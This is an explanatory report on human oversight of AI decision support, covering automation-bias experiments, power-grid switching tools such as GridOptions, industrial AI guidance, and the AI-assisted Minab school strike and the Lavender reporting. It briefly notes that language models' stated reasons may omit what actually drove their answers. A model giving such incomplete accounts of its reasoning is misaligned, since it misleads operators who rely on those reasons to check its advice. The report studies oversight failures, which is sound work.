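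A more basic limit is that a confidence figure reflects only the information the model has been given. If that information doesn't include the parallel line's imminent return, the model may give wrong advice with high confidence. Its confidence may look no different in the 40 hours when the operator ought to overrule it than in the rest.

### Asking for the person's judgment first

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three ways of making people think before they accepted advice. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. The three designs did about equally well. Taken together, they raised accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% that people reached without AI.

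Accuracy across all the meals was 57% with these designs and 56% with an ordinary explanation. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people did somewhat worse when the advice was good, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. The trade-off is worthwhile if accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. Participants rated the demanding designs as more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from them. People also tended to do better on the AI's mistakes with the systems they trusted and liked less, so a company that chooses a design by user ratings could easily choose the wrong one.

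Judging first may have a different drawback for experts, who could end up underusing the AI's advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate. In one of these studies, those who saw the advice first decided faster and felt more confident. Writing down a judgment first is feasible when an operator has an hour to decide, but not thirty seconds.

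### Giving evidence for several options

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a larger change, called evaluative AI. Miller compares two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most decision support systems resemble Bluster, and this may lead people to fixate on one answer.

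Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The most successful formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI should make this approach easier.

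Le and colleagues tested a version of the proposal in two experiments in which laypeople judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for it, another saw the evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three answers. The third group made the most accurate decisions. It agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than the first group did, but also with slightly fewer of the right ones.

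The program measured each piece of evidence like this:

weight = log [ probability of the evidence if the answer is true ÷ its probability if the answer is false ]

Suppose the wind was high in 60% of past hours that ended in an overload and 20% of those that didn't. High wind then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of an overload. If demand was low in 30% of the overload hours and 60% of the others, low demand has a weight of about −0.7. The total for an hour with both is 0.4 in favour. If only 5% of all hours end in an overload, and the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, they raise the probability to only about 7%, but an operator could easily take the positive total as a prediction of an overload. Le and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of houses in the three price bands. A control room would have to display the overall rate of overloads next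 to the evidence.

Miller admits that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster, but that is weak evidence of what they would choose after dozens of cases in a day. Participants in Buçinca's experiment found the more demanding designs more complex. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) takes a similar view and includes critical infrastructure among the suitable fields.

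A less demanding compromise is to show the case for a second answer only when the model's confidence in its first is low. Bansal and colleagues tried this, and participants became less willing to agree with the AI when its confidence was low. The participants' accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

### Deciding in advance what justifies overruling

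The company can help operators overrule the model correctly more often by listing information the model never receives, such as phone calls, the crew's plans and damage that someone has just seen. An operator who disagrees with the model can then check whether the reason is on the list. If it isn't, the disagreement is probably like the 160 in which the model is usually right. The software can also warn of an unusual combination of inputs, as the message about bathrooms did.

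The list of reasons for overruling the model is only a guess until the company counts how often operators were right. To make that count possible, operators have to record their own judgment before they see the advice, at least in a sample of hours, and give a reason whenever they overrule it. When someone took a precaution, engineers also have to work out what would have happened without it. If operators were right in 30 of 40 disagreements about the crew's plans, the true rate is probably between 60% and 86%, so they should keep overruling the model for that reason. If they were right in three of only four disagreements, the company would learn almost nothing. When a reason keeps proving right, the company can add the information behind it to the model's inputs, so that operators have one less thing to watch for.

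Operators also need practice at recognising the model's mistakes. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who work with opaque systems as *handlers*, like those who work with dogs, and distinguishes whether a system can do a task from whether it will do so under varied conditions. Operators may wait months to see the overload model fail in a storm. The company can give them this experience sooner by having them work through past hours that include the model's failures and showing them the true result after each hour.

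## Running power grids and industrial plants

The overload alarm warns that a line is in danger, but control room operators must also decide how to respond. They usually follow the N-1 security rule, which requires every line to stay within its limit even if any one part of the grid fails. *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025) describes how the French operator RTE applies the rule to its 63 and 90 kilovolt lines. Some of these run above roads or buildings, where an overheated line could endanger people, so RTE forbids overloads both in normal operation and after a failure.

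Suppose the power company's line and the parallel line can each carry 480 megawatts, and each now carries 300. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed and the power had no third route, the other would have to carry all 600. So the operator has to reduce the total to 480 before either line fails.

One way to relieve congested power lines is to redispatch generators, cutting output on one side of the lines and raising it on the other, but this is expensive. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that managing congestion cost Germany €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, and that redispatch often relies on conventional power plants, which adds to emissions.

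The operator can also reroute power by switching, which costs very little. The simplest switching action disconnects a line. Others rearrange the connections inside a substation, which has two or more *busbars*, the heavy conductors that join its lines, generators and customers. A switch called a coupler normally links the busbars into a single electrical point. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two points, and the flow of power then depends on what is connected to each busbar.

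### Why people cannot search all the options

A substation with ten connections and two busbars has up to 2⁹ = 512 arrangements, because each connection can go on either busbar and swapping the busbars changes nothing. Each further connection doubles the number. On one European grid, Westerbeck and colleagues counted 168,596 ways to rearrange a single substation and 318 lines and transformers that an operator could disconnect. Choosing three rearrangements and two disconnections gives about 10¹⁹ combinations. Their program tried 768,064 of them in three minutes, and at that speed trying them all would take over 70 million years.

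Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes for this step, and those in Belgium try to finish in under 30. They mostly rely on experience. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project page from Britain's grid operator, calls the process "wholly manual" and describes a 2025 study of whether software could automate it.

Testing one switch at a time is no shortcut, because switches interact, as wind and maintenance do in the overload network. Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke (2026), in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization*, describe two overloaded parallel lines that an operator can relieve only by switching off both. Suppose 900 megawatts can travel over two short lines, which can carry 380 each, or over a longer route of three lines, which can carry 500 each. Each short line attracts four times as much power as the whole long route:

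| Lines in service | Short line 1 | Short line 2 | Each long line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 400 | 400 | 33 |
| Short line 1 off | – | 720 | 60 |
| Both short lines off | – | – | 300 |

Switching off one short line makes the problem much worse, but switching off both solves it. Even if one of the long lines then fails, the other two carry 450 each. Donkiewicz and colleagues found 107 cases on artificial grids in which the best solution used two switches. In 28 of them, at least one of the two would have raised costs on its own.

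### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

A trained neural network can recommend a switching action almost instantly, but the operator can't see the reason for the recommendation. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tried to solve this by copying a network into a decision tree, a process called distillation. They used a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions.

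They first trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. The score rewarded keeping the grid running with spare capacity and penalised overloads and blackouts. They then recorded the network's choices whenever any line exceeded 85% of its limit. Because the network chose partly at random, favouring the actions it rated highest, they recorded three choices for each situation. They trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves, or end points, to predict the recorded choices. For comparison, they trained a random forest of 100 much larger trees.

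In test situations, the tree recommended the network's first choice 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time. Each controller then ran the grid by itself in 100 simulations, which lasted three weeks unless the grid failed first:

| Controller | Average time before failure or the end | Runs that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.5 days | 3 |
| Neural network | 13.5 days | 37 |
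| Decision tree | 16.4 days | 59 |
| Random forest | 16.4 days | 59 |

The decision tree did better than the neural network it was copied from, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest three reasons. First, the network's training was incomplete, so it sometimes picked a worse action when it rated several about equally, whereas the tree always gives the same answer in the same situation. Second, the tree learned only from stressed situations, where the choice of action matters most. Third, trees are well suited to yes/no facts about which busbar something is connected to, and these may be a simpler guide to switching than line loads.

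Making the network always take its top choice would be an easy test of the first reason. If it then did as well as the tree, the improvement would have come from removing the randomness.

There is some evidence against the third reason. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained a different kind of controller on a similar 14-substation grid, and it learned fastest when it was given only the loads on the lines. Their best controller, which simulates the consequences of its actions before choosing one, kept the grid running for 98.43% of the available time on average. The network that Dmitruka and Freivalds copied reached 64%, and their tree reached 78%. The tests weren't identical, since Zetto and colleagues used four-week runs, but the network that Dmitruka and Freivalds copied was probably weak and so easy to beat. A small tree that copies a strong controller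 might lose much more of its performance.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured which inputs each controller relied on, by scrambling the inputs and seeing how much this mattered. The network relied mainly on line loads, while the tree relied mainly on connections inside substations. The tree is therefore a readable replacement for the network, but it doesn't explain the network's decisions. If both recommend the same switch, the tree's rule might be that a certain line is on the first busbar. An operator who gives that as the network's reason may well be wrong, because the network was probably responding to an overloaded line. In about a fifth of the test situations, the tree's recommendation wasn't the network's first choice. But if the company replaces the network with the tree, the rule faithfully explains what the tree recommends.

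This measure is less reliable when inputs are related, as loads and connections are, but the difference also appears in the tree, where the first tests are mostly about connections. One branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples, and its main recommendation is to rearrange substation 8. An engineer can learn a lot from reading that branch alone, although reaching some leaves takes up to 18 tests.

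The tree was readable, but it wasn't always safe. In one simulation that lasted the full three weeks, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but RTE's rule would not, and counting completed runs doesn't reveal this problem. Dmitruka and Freivalds would add filters that block dangerous actions, checks for what happens if a line fails, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions. They also warn that the tree may do badly when familiar connections occur with unfamiliar loads. Their study covers only one small grid and 100 test runs, so it can't show whether the method would work on a national grid.

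### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

GridOptions suggests switching plans to operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. Jan Viebahn of TenneT, who co-wrote that paper, also helped develop the tool. The AI in GridOptions is search and optimisation, and *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) mentions machine learning only as a possible way to make the tool faster. Even so, GridOptions makes far too many calculations for an operator to follow.

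The full method produces a set of plans for the next day:

1. For each hour, the program takes the forecasts of supply and demand and calculates how power would flow under every permitted arrangement, both normally and after each possible failure. It uses a simplified calculation to save time and allows at most three open couplers.
2. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours in a row.
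3. It links the hourly arrangements into plans for the whole day and gives each plan a cost, which is a weighted sum of line loads, the amount of switching and similar aims. It finds the cheapest plans, then repeats this with many random sets of weights, so nobody has to decide in advance how much each aim matters.
4. It groups plans that use the same substations and keeps the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 plans in total.
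5. It recalculates the flows for these plans with the full power-flow software that TenneT already uses.

Operators see a table that compares the plans hour by hour. It gives the highest line load in normal operation, the highest load after a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. An operator can also open a plan to see the result of each failure, or a diagram of the switches in each substation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this evaluative AI, because it gives evidence about several options and leaves the choice to the operator. The evidence shows what each plan would do, which the operator needs to know more than how the program found it.

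Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removes nearly all of the day's overloads. These are calculated effects, and they don't show how often operators choose the plans or how much money the plans save. The first version covered only nine substations in one part of the 110 kilovolt grid, although de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, give the number as eight.

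The version that TenneT first put into use works from a fixed shortlist of plans. The developers run the search on past days, go through the results with operators and agree on the shortlist, which they might update once a month. Each evening, the program only recalculates what those plans would do the next day. The search took too long to run every evening, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan before they could safely use it. With a shortlist, TenneT may miss the best plan for an unusual day, but operators have time to learn the plans on it.

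### Checking an option without knowing how anyone found it

A grid operator has no quick way to check a forecast of tomorrow's wind. A proposal to open or close a switch is easier to check, because the operator can use the laws of electricity and a forecast of supply and demand to calculate where the power will flow. The calculation is the same whether the proposal came from a search program, a neural network or a colleague's hunch.

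The simplified version treats the flow along a line from A to B as

flow = b(θ_A − θ_B)

where b measures how readily the line carries power, and θ_A and θ_B are the voltage angles at its two ends, which describe the timing of the alternating current there. At every point in the grid, the power that arrives must equal the power that leaves. Together, these conditions give a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve very quickly. To check N-1 security, the program removes one line or other element, solves the equations again, and repeats this for every failure on its list.

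The full calculation also includes voltage levels and energy losses. It is much slower and sometimes finds no solution, which can be a sign that voltages would collapse. Westerbeck and colleagues used the simplified version to search and the full version to check the results. On one of their two grids, only 16.9% of the candidate plans passed. About a quarter failed because the full calculation showed that they would not reduce the overloads or would overload more lines, and many others failed because it found no solution. Without the second check, an operator could have received many plans that didn't work.

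Donkiewicz and colleagues describe a case from the German grid in which two circuits would have reached 132% and 130% of their limits after a single failure. Their program proposed opening two couplers, which would split one substation into three parts. According to the full calculation, this would reduce the loads to 107% and 110%. Redispatch had to remove the remaining overload, but the combination cost 20.4% less than redispatch alone. An engineer can check the loads without understanding the optimisation that led to the proposal.

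These calculations leave out several things that could make a plan unsafe or unwise:

- They describe the grid once it has settled after a change. They don't show whether it would remain stable in the first moments after a fault, or whether the equipment could withstand a short circuit. Westerbeck and colleagues leave both questions to the operators.
- A plan may be safe at the beginning and end but unsafe halfway through the switching. *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) points out that controllers trained by reinforcement learning give no guarantee about these intermediate states.
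- The program checks only the failures on its list. Donkiewicz and colleagues report a case in which another method had left out a failure, which became critical after the switching.
- If the forecast is wrong, the calculated flows will be wrong too. An operator can repeat the calculation with more wind or less demand to see whether the plan still works.

Checking one option also can't show whether a better one exists. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, using a very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. They compared two ways of searching 252,094 arrangements. An evolutionary search makes random changes to good plans and keeps the best results. An exact method finds every plan worth considering, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on all four of TenneT's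 aims and better on one. The aims are low line loads, few open couplers, few changes during the day and few hours away from the normal arrangement.

The exact method found plans that kept every line within its limit with a single change during the day, at least in the simplified calculation. The evolutionary search found none, however many changes it made. An operator who saw only the evolutionary search's results could have checked every plan correctly and still paid for unnecessary redispatch. The exact search took less than three minutes, although calculating the flows beforehand took much longer.

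### Asking operators why they would refuse

A plan that passes every calculation can still be one that no operator would use. Researchers from the grid companies Elia and TenneT and a German research centre showed operators proposed grid arrangements and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) lists constraints for future software based on the answers. For example, switching should not create congestion elsewhere or push voltages outside safe limits. Operators also want few switching actions and must coordinate with neighbouring grids.

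When an operator rejects a plan proposed by software, the reason can help developers improve the program. If the plan would overload a line in a neighbouring grid, the developers can add that line to the calculation, and the program will stop proposing such plans. Other reasons may depend on facts that the program never receives, such as how busy the control room is that evening, and the operator must continue to take those into account.

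An operator's reason for refusing may also be wrong. Donkiewicz and colleagues found that the best solution in one case split a substation into three parts, which is less common than splitting it into two. If developers banned every arrangement that operators found unfamiliar, they would lose some of the best options. It is safer to calculate afterwards what the rejected plans would have done and keep only the constraints that prevented real problems.

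Donkiewicz and colleagues presented seven of their program's solutions to staff from all four German transmission operators. The staff found all seven plausible at first assessment, and all seven passed the full power-flow check. But the staff said some actions might not be worth the effort, for instance because they would require coordinating with people at a power plant. This extra work may cancel out the calculated saving.

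The best plan that Elia's search program found for one grid cut the total overload from 2,637 megawatts to 905 by disconnecting two lines or transformers and splitting two substations. Another plan cut it to 918 megawatts without splitting any substations. The 13-megawatt difference is about the size of a typical forecast error, so operators would probably prefer the simpler plan.

Planners at two European grid operators were testing Elia's program in May 2026. Its developers hope the trial will show how much it saves and how well it helps operators. In simulations of 71 past days, the German project's program reduced redispatch by about 7% compared with no switching. German operators already do some switching by hand, so the real saving could be smaller.

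### Guidance for industrial plants

Power stations, water works and factories use *operational technology*, computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance deals mainly with machine learning and language models.

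The guidance lists lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct, and systems harder to audit. A plant may therefore take longer to recover from a fault. The agencies recommend readable models and explanation tools where possible, but say it is an open question whether current tools are good enough for operational technology.

The guidance is more definite about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". One reason is that these models can invent plausible but false information, which could lead an operator to run equipment unsafely. Language models have become much more capable since the guidance appeared, but operators still can't treat a model's stated reasons as a safety check, because those reasons may leave out what influenced the answer.

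A plant often has no equivalent of a power-flow calculation, so its staff need other ways to check a model's advice. The guidance suggests training them to compare it with other sensor readings, such as vibration or temperature, and with what their own senses tell them. It also says they should know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. In a fictional example, a company wants a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk is that staff will replace good equipment too early. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 generators will fail in the next month. The model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of its 59 warnings, or 15%, are right. Such warnings are useful for prompting a quick vibration test, but replacing a generator after each one would be very wasteful.

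For critical actions, the guidance wants people to take part in the decision. It advises particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices. The experiments in the previous section show that a person who sees the advice may simply accept it, so a plant needs protections that still work when the operator makes a mistake. The guidance includes several:

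- Set safe operating limits, and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below an agreed threshold.
- Log the AI's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later work out what happened.
- Test the AI away from the working plant first, and plan how to bypass or replace it if it fails.
- Send data out of the plant's network to the AI where possible, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant that an attacker could use.
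- Require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, to report signs that it may give bad advice, and to let the operator turn it off.

The tools that grid operators have tested or described since then follow part of this advice. Elia's program and the German one both propose plans, check them with a full power-flow calculation and leave the decision to a person. Neither uses a neural network to choose the switches, although TenneT's researchers suggest training one to imitate their exact search and give advice in near real time. The power-flow check would be just as useful with such a network.

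Manual control works as a fallback only if staff can still do it. The guidance warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and recommends maintaining them. At a grid company, planners could work out the switching by hand on some evenings before looking at the program's plans. Comparing the two would also show how often the planners find something the program missed.

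## Choosing military targets

A grid operator can calculate what a switch will do before anyone touches it, but someone who reviews a military target usually has to establish a fact that no formula can settle, such as whether a building that once belonged to a naval base still does. A current photograph or an internet search can often settle it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, apparently because US military records still listed the building as part of a base.

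### From sensor data to a strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the six phases of targeting in US doctrine. Commanders set objectives, and staff develop and rank targets and work out which weapons would suit each one. A commander then decides, forces plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The table follows a planned strike on a building, and its times are rough estimates.

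| Step | What a model may contribute | What a reviewer can check | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting images and signals | Detects objects or changes in satellite and drone pictures | The pictures themselves, and older ones of the same place | Minutes |
| Identifying the site | Matches it with existing records and summarises documents | When someone last confirmed the record, and what maps and websites show | Minutes to an hour, or days if it takes a new picture |
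| Ranking the sites | Scores them or puts them in order | Which facts the ranking depends on, and whether it fits the commander's aims | Minutes, if the software displays those facts |
| Choosing a weapon | Suggests munitions and fuel loads | Who is likely to be nearby at that hour | Minutes to hours |
| Approving the strike | Collects the earlier results on one screen | Whether anyone did the earlier checks, and what doubts remain | Hours for a planned strike, seconds for an incoming missile |
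| Assessing the result | Compares pictures from before and after | Whether the strike hit its target, and whether the records about the target were right | Days to weeks |

A mistake in identifying the site can easily go unnoticed in the later steps, because the person who chooses a weapon and the lawyer who reviews the strike both assume that the building is military. Just Security points out that a legal review of the old classification would not have revealed the error at Minab.

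The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, for much of this work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon created in April 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the current system combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

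Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti, however, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents and that language models are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Reviewers can check a summary against the documents, but they need separate evidence for a suggested target, especially since a language model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced it.

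"Maven recommended it" could mean that a trained model scored the site, that a language model picked it out of many reports, or that an ordinary database search returned every building with a military label. Anyone could follow an ordinary search, so it would be a black box only if it were kept secret.

### The school in Minab

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials, often through a second news outlet.

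- Between 2013 and 2016, Iranians separated the building from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. They put up a fence, removed watchtowers, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went on classifying it as part of the base, according to Just Security.
- In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder takes this from the Los Angeles Times, and adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database.
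- In 2025, the Pentagon ended a programme to reduce harm to civilians, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, as Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports.
- Before the strike, senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes this to CNN's sources, two of whom said that the commanders did it for "expediency".
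- On 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during morning lessons. The US is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.
- On 11 March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported that the US military had made a "targeting error".
- On 18 March, former officers and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people, and not AI, were to blame.
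- In April, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an investigation report, according to members of Congress. CENTCOM still had it in July.
- On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission published its own findings.
- Later in September, Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review, citing people involved in it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the account. Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and some CENTCOM staff placed too much confidence in those recommendations. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

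The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, and no published report appears to have followed.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children. Just Security gives at least 165 and Turse at least 175. The Associated Press and CNN, both citing Iranian state media, report 168 people and 168 children plus 14 adults, respectively. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security reports three and the UN mission two.

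### What remains in dispute

The UN mission's findings are the most detailed official ones so far. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press article, says that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact. That would rule out a stray missile meant for the base next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime, but its report has no binding legal force, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. CENTCOM's commander has said only, in May, that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

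Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, says the mission found that the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it well enough. This complicates the explanation based on an old record, though both accounts could be true. Staff who believed that the building belonged to the base would have found it easy to believe that a commander was inside. But recent intelligence about a person would also mean that someone had been thinking about this site in particular, which would make the failure to look at it again harder to excuse.

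Albergotti's sources say that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven recommended the site from records that already listed it as military. On both accounts, people made the false classification, but the accounts differ on whether the software made reviewers less careful afterwards. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence, and their account is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, but outsiders cannot tell how much the overconfidence contributed without seeing the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) has a headline that goes well beyond Bloomberg's account, which also lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts as causes.

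The US military made a similar mistake without any such software in 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

### Which failures an explanation would have exposed

A perfectly faithful explanation, had Maven provided one, might have shown that the site ranked highly because the target database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. This would have accurately described how the software ranked the site, and it could easily have reassured a hurried reviewer.

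| Reported failure | Would explaining the model have exposed it? | What could have exposed or prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The database still classified the school as military | Only by pointing reviewers to the record | Comparing old and new pictures, or searching the internet |
| The analyst's note of 2019 never reached the database | No, because the software never received the note | Linking the two systems |
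| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | No, because people had already seen the warnings | A rule that holds back a site until someone re-verifies it |
| No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site | No | Enough specialists, with the authority to delay a strike |
| Staff trusted the recommendations too much | Perhaps, by showing how little lay behind them | A check by someone who has not seen the recommendation |

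A counterfactual explanation might have helped most. If reviewers had read "without the military classification, this site would not be on the list", they would have known that the recommendation depended on one record, and could have asked when someone last confirmed it. They would also have realised that the recommendation only appeared to corroborate the record, since it would be wrong whenever the record was. Just Security raises this concern in particular, writing that the software may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan.

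The date of the last confirmation would have been even more useful, and displaying it takes no research into explainability. However, CNN's account suggests that the databases did contain warnings about the age of the data, and that commanders went ahead without waiting for an answer. If so, an explanation would not have helped them.

Newer pictures might not have been enough either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If both reports are right, the old pictures already showed a separate building with a sports field, but someone still had to notice what that meant. Albergotti's sources say the changes were subtle and reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared the picture with an earlier one.

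AI could have made that comparison. Albergotti describes a usual practice in which reviewers who spot an anomaly send the site to a computer vision system that compares satellite images in fine detail. This procedure fails when the reviewers notice nothing, and it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison for Minab. The military could instead run the comparison on every fixed site before a campaign and also search public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed the map search. A crude program would be good enough. If it wrongly flagged 200 of 1,000 sites and each took half an hour to clear, checking the false alarms would take 100 hours.

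The underlying records also need repair, because a better model that reads the same database will still treat the school as a naval facility. The official target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

### How much time the reviewers needed

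Albergotti reports that people review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each check took half an hour, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. About 21 reviewers could do that in 48 hours if each worked two 12-hour shifts. At eight hours per target, the military would need more than 330 reviewers. Checks as difficult as Minab's seem closer to half an hour, because Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses, although a reviewer might have needed longer to be satisfied that the building had no military use.

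The shortage of time therefore resulted partly from a choice about staffing. Software that speeds up planning also increases the number of reviewers a command needs. If a planner can prepare a target every five minutes and each target takes half an hour to check, every planner keeps six reviewers busy. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

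### Rules that people wrote: the Patriot incidents

Readable rules can fail in much the same way. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software compared the aircraft's flight with criteria that engineers had written, without machine learning. The British inquiry found the criteria much too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification signal had also failed. In early April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

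An engineer could have read the criteria in advance and asked which friendly aircraft would meet them, but the crew had almost no time to do so with what looked like a missile heading towards them. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. A readable model helps in an emergency only if someone has examined it beforehand, as researchers did with the pneumonia model that wrongly treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

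At Minab, the building had stood in the same place for years and nobody had to decide within seconds. But the crews and the targeting staff both saw a label that fitted the rules. Apart from the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed, neither group had been given a reason to question the label in time.

### Twenty seconds per person: the reporting on Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to identify people as potential targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found that it was right about 90%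 of the time. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, according to the same sources.

If the 90% figure held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Confirming that a target was male would have caught hardly any of these errors, because it doesn't distinguish militants from other men. To find them, an officer would have needed to look at the phone records or other evidence behind the score.

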